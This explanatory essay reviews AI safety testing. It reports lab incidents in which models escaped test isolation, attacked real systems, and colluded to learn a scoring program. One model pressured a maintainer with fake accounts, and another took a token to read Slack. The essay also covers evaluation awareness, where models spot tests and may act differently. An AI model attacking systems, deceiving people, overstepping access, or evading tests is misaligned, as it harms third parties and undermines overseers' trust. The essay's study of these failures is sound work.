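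Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* that the institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs of a fictional scenario. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to press that person to accept it. The attempt failed, and the institute found no real-world harm.

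Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%), far below the 82% in Anthropic's simulated exercise. The two rates cover different actions under different conditions, but the gap supports Anthropic's warning that its auditor may produce higher rates than a fixed environment would.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the institute's own experiments. When a run becomes too long for a model to read in full, software replaces the earlier record with a summary. The researchers edited the summary that Mythos 5 would have received just before it submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let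 the model continue with simulated tools or asked it about the situation.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the test's limits. But with all 16 edits, it still continued the attack in every sample. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 samples.

In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, one clear statement that a system was real always stopped the original plan. The results may differ partly because of where the information appeared. Anthropic put its statement in the latest result the model had seen, whereas the institute put its edits in a summary and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. The attacks and the wording also differed, so neither experiment establishes a general rule about what will stop the model.

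Six of the seven models in the institute's comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, possibly in part because it more often suspected a test. These results are direct evidence against using a model's answers about a situation to predict how it will act during a long task.

### OpenAI, Google and Meta

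OpenAI's incident, which prompted Anthropic's search, differed in cause and scale. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's models had instead used a connection that was already open.

METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents took part in the attack. METR concluded that the agents were trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Testing one agent at a time could not have revealed this cooperation. METR also found that 7% of the records it examined were spoofed, which is a problem for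 any method that relies on run records as evidence.

Anthropic's simulated exercises included a simplified version of this attack, and none of its production models carried it out. The researchers also deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 in environments that rewarded cheating, and that version carried out the attack in 38% of runs. Anthropic takes this as evidence that rewarding cheating during training can raise the risk of such attacks.

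Google and Meta have had incidents too. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to employees and to records beyond the incidents. It does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR in October, covers Anthropic's account of related risks but is based solely on Anthropic's own report. The UK institute's experiments are therefore the closest to an outside check on the claim of biased reasoning, but they concern a different incident.

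### The case for each explanation

The strongest evidence for the operational explanation is that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* argues that they were a problem in the test supply chain rather than four independent model failures, because the same partner had built every environment. The testers had also given the models false information, the target had become unreachable in two cases, and one model repeatedly tried to leave.

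The evidence for misalignment comes mainly from what happened after the models reached the internet. Good evidence that the situation was real changed what Mythos 5 said but not what it did, which suggests that false information was not the whole explanation. Opus 4.7 already recognised that its target was real. In the UK incident, the testers had deliberately opened the connection, and Mythos 5 still tried to deceive a real person.

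In its September assessment, Anthropic accepts both explanations. The configuration error let the models reach real systems, and biased reasoning and recklessness help explain why they attacked them. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack and other safeguards are active. But its exercises testing whether models would cross boundaries used ordinary software and data work, and Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits in 59% of those runs.

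## Predicting behaviour after release from tests before it

Anthropic thinks reckless behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, but doesn't estimate how often it will happen. OpenAI has started to estimate how often a new model will misbehave in real conversations, then count how often it does so after release. Most safety tests can't supply such an estimate, because testers fill them with prompts they expect to cause trouble. A model that fails on 10% of those prompts might fail in one real conversation in a thousand, or one in a million.

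In December 2025, OpenAI introduced "production evaluations", which are built from real user traffic. Their 2026 successor, deployment simulation, uses slightly refined versions of the same categories of misaligned behaviour. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe and test deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

### Replaying real conversations

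The researchers pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with an existing model. They remove everything after each chosen message and have the new model write the next reply. The sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software strips out identifying details first. The sample also excludes business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts cover only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

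A language model then grades each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or harm to vulnerable users, such as harassment or reinforcing delusions. The other nine include inventing a tool's results, claiming to have finished work that isn't done, and "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast for each kind is the share of replies that show it. After release, the same grader checks the new model's real replies.

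The same grader produces both numbers, so they can match even if it misses the same subtle deceptions each time. A close match therefore shows that the replayed replies resemble the real ones, but not that the grader found all the misbehaviour.

### Forecasts and outcomes for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. They made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcome. They registered a first set of these before release, then improved the simulation and fixed a second set the day before they looked at the results. The table shows some forecasts from the second set, in cases per 100,000 replies.

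| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be about 7 or 15. But misbehaviour rates often change little from one model to the next. Going by the published figures, a forecast that GPT-5.4 would have the same rates as GPT-5.2 would also have had a median error of about 1.5 times. The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories but was no better overall on the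 researchers' main statistical measure. It also made the largest single error, on calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as forecast.

Williams and colleagues emphasise the categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation's forecast was closer than the old rate to the actual rate in eight of these eleven categories. But nobody knows before release which categories will change that much, and copying the old rate is bound to do badly on them. A developer could instead pick the categories where the simulation forecasts a change that large. By the published figures, there were eight such categories for GPT-5.4, and the simulation beat the old rate in four of them.

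When the real rate of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave, did so in 7. Three of their six misses involved extremist content, where the usual tests had found no failures in any model and so predicted no change.

An automated search of the simulated replies would also have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it. The researchers knew of no other significant new misbehaviour in those releases, so the evidence that the method can find unlisted problems is one success in hindsight.

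To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment. Since the model and the conversations now matched real use, any large gap had to come from the simulation. Flaws in the simulation accounted for most of the biggest errors, and without them the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers mainly suspect that their software generated replies differently from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed.

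That is encouraging for forecasts about the next similar model, but all four models were closely related, and people probably used them in similar ways. People may ask a model with new tools to do things nobody requested before, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the forecasts would stay accurate after such a change.

OpenAI and other companies generally can't share private conversations with outside researchers, so Williams and colleagues tried using 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Even with these old conversations, they correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time.

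### Agents that use tools

Replaying a chat requires only the text of the conversation, but an agent's next step may also depend on files, websites and databases that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. The second model had access to the original record, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services.

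To measure realism, the researchers showed a third model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They had repeatedly adjusted the instructions for both the simulator and the judge, so a new judge might be better at telling the two apart.

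When GPT-5.4 redid its own past tasks this way, its rates of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones. The researchers also forecast rates for GPT-5.5, but they don't compare those forecasts with what GPT-5.5 later did. So for agents, the published evidence shows that the simulation can reproduce a known model's behaviour, which is easier than predicting a new model's.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, applies the method to 54,218 Codex tasks. Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each redid the final turn of every task. A monitor looked for actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. It flagged 34 of Astra's attempts (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret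 token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

Astra had 53% fewer flags, but the counts are small, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 69% if the flags are independent. However, the monitor flagged Astra more often for one behaviour, searching for credentials. OpenAI presents the figures as a guide to risk inside the company, because customers' tasks may differ from employees'.

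Both versions of the method replace only the last turn, which can include many tool calls, so all the work before it comes from another model. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from simulating several turns. Still, an agent that works for days creates much of its own situation, so a test that starts from another model's work can miss situations that only the new agent would get into.

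### Failures too rare to appear in a test

If an agent completes N independent tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. An agent with failure rate p has a (1 − p)ᴺ chance of showing no failures in N tests, and this chance is 5% when p is roughly ln 20 / N, or about 3/N.

For 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.1%, which still allows 1,000 failures in a million uses. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a million takes about three million clean tests. Hoeffding's inequality would give a much looser limit of about 2.2% for the same 3,000 tests. Both methods assume that tests and later uses come from the same distribution.

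The rule applies to results in system cards. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs. In 20,000 further runs, the prompt explained the harm false labels would cause, and Astra falsified none. The true rate with that prompt could still be as high as about one in 6,700, even on this task.

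Replaying more conversations helps only up to a point. OpenAI says the method can detect behaviours that occur as rarely as about once in 200,000 messages. A simulation of one million conversations has a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in ten million, yet that failure would happen about 100 times in a billion conversations.

Searching for unfamiliar kinds of failure requires even more data, because one odd reply among hundreds of thousands is easy to overlook. In the GPT-5.4 study, Williams and colleagues assumed their search would detect any new type of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 real conversations, they could rule out only new types more common than about one in 35,000.

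### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to overcome this limit in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by learning more from each test. A pass shows only that one sampled answer was acceptable. Since a language model's output is partly random, the same query might produce a bad answer on another attempt. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces a bad answer its elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many answers or, when the bad answer is a specific sentence, by calculating it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

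A query with a one in 1,000 chance of eliciting unwanted behaviour will almost always pass a single test, so distinguishing it from a harmless query requires measured elicitation probabilities rather than a pass-or-fail record.

The next step is to rank the queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Q(100) marks off the riskiest 1% of queries, and Q(100,000) is roughly the worst that a developer should expect among 100,000. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities usually follow a regular pattern, which the statistical theory of extreme values had led them to expect:

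−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

The constants C and k depend on the model, the behaviour and the kind of query. The pattern is a straight line when plotted on suitable scales. The researchers fit this line to the ten riskiest queries in the test and then extend it.

Suppose, for example, that Q(100) is one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) and Q(1,000) is one in 1,000 (10⁻³). The exponent has shrunk in size by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Under the formula, it shrinks by a quarter of its remaining size each time n grows tenfold.

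| Riskiest query among | Exponent | Chance of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | −3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 1 in 178 |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 1 in 49 |

A developer who tested 1,000 of these queries once each would probably see no failures, but could still forecast that one query in 100,000 would fail about 2% of the time.

Many small risks also add up. If each query gets one answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the chance that query i gets a bad answer. For 10,000 queries that each have a one-in-10,000 chance, this comes to 63%.

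### How accurate the extrapolation was

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers measured the elicitation probabilities of up to 1,000 queries and forecast the results for much larger sets. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries, not just the riskiest.

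The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low. The last two rows use 1,000 test queries.

| Forecast | Error, fit to riskiest queries | Error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one bad answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

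An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the rest were off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so errors of that size could still be small in absolute terms. The method underestimated the worst query's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they falsely reassure developers.

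Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence. A smaller experiment sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of information. Its average error for the worst query was only a factor of about 1.5 (0.17 orders of magnitude).

The researchers also wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They forecast how likely the worst set was to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no test query had raised the probability above one half, compared with 0.18 for forecasts using the bell curve. A multiple-choice answer may also differ from what an agent does during a task.

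The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because the researchers drew both from one pool. After release, however, attackers change their approach when one fails, and users find new purposes for a model. If a behaviour appears only under a condition that none of the test queries contains, the elicitation probabilities of those queries may give no sign of it, even if they are measured accurately.

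The largest forecasts also covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the test. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to hold for billions of queries, but checking this directly would be too expensive. They suggest updating the forecast during deployment, when real queries replace the assumed ones. Williams and colleagues also suggest replaying more of the conversations likely to cause trouble, then correcting the estimated rate for this oversampling.

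### When a model recognises a test

Testing can itself cause a distribution shift. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell, or its tendency to suspect, that someone is testing it. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, its test results show how it behaves when it has that suspicion, and more tests of the same kind won't correct the resulting error in predicting its behaviour after release.

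Williams and colleagues used three measures of whether GPT-5.2 could tell that it was being tested. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a record came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", a broader category that covers any reasoning about grading or oversight.

| Source of the records | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
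|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench software tasks | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The first column measures whether the model can recognise a test when asked, and the others measure what it wrote without being asked. GPT-5.2 could recognise every SWE-Bench record as a test, mostly from obvious signs such as the format of the request, but its reasoning during those tasks never mentioned an alignment test. Written reasoning may leave out suspicions the model has, while asking directly may overstate them because the question raises the possibility.

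Averages also hide large differences between tests. Almost all the explicit mentions in the scheming tests came from one scenario about sabotaging safety research, where the rate was 44%. The rate was zero in eight of the other fourteen scenarios.

Astra mentions tests more often than its predecessor, Sol. In the simulated Codex tasks, OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of Astra's records and 2.8% of Sol's. In Apollo's more artificial scenarios, the figure for Astra was 41.1% at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and only three days of testing, Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

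Training seems to be one cause of evaluation awareness. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on tests of OpenAI's models, reports that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between early and late stages of one training run. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one set of scenarios rose from 20% to 80% during training. Anthropic had used very similar scenarios in that training, so the model may have learned to recognise that kind of test rather than tests in general.

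### What awareness changes

A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than it would in real use, which would make the test falsely reassuring. It might also behave worse, because it believes its actions can't cause harm. OpenAI reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Anthropic's replays of its security incidents provide the clearest experimental evidence that such beliefs can matter. In these replays, one model always stopped when its reasoning began with a statement that the situation was real.

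The UK AI Security Institute couldn't determine from its tests whether Astra would attack real systems. It put the model in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out using it more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes it correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly judges that the environment is simulated, the results are weak evidence of how it would behave on real systems. But earlier models from another company had wrongly dismissed real systems as simulated, so Astra's judgement might not reliably keep it from attacking them.

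Some evidence suggests that awareness of being tested often makes little difference. OpenAI repeated its comparison of Astra and Sol on Codex tasks after removing every task in which either model's reasoning showed such awareness. Astra then had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, close to the original 53%, so visible awareness doesn't explain why Astra looked safer.

The check covers only awareness that the models put into words. It also compares two models, so it could miss an effect that lowered both their rates by the same proportion. Tasks in which a model mentions a test may differ from the rest in other ways, and removing them doesn't show what the model would have done in the same task if it hadn't suspected a test.

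Williams and colleagues also had a monitor estimate how strongly explicit awareness had influenced GPT-5.2's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average was 1.14 in the scheming tests, 0.05 in the reward-hacking tests and 0 in SWE-Bench. These averages include every record, and only 1.2% of the reward-hacking records mentioned an alignment test, so the influence could still have been strong in those few cases. For metagaming, the average influence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests and 0.08 in real use. The monitor judged influence by reading the model's reasoning, which is weaker evidence than changing the model's belief and observing what it does.

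Realistic tests remove many of the cues that give a test away. In ordinary chat, GPT-5.2 classified simulated conversations as tests about as often as real ones. Realistic tests are harder to build for agents, because every file and tool response has to be consistent with the rest. When GPT-5.6 Sol compared Astra's simulated Codex work with the original records, it mistook the simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time, somewhat below the 50% expected from guessing. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of simulated cases, compared with 0.76% of cases in the original records. Several different models had produced those records, so part of the gap may reflect Astra's greater tendency to suspect a test. A more capable judge may also notice flaws in the simulation that Sol doesn't.
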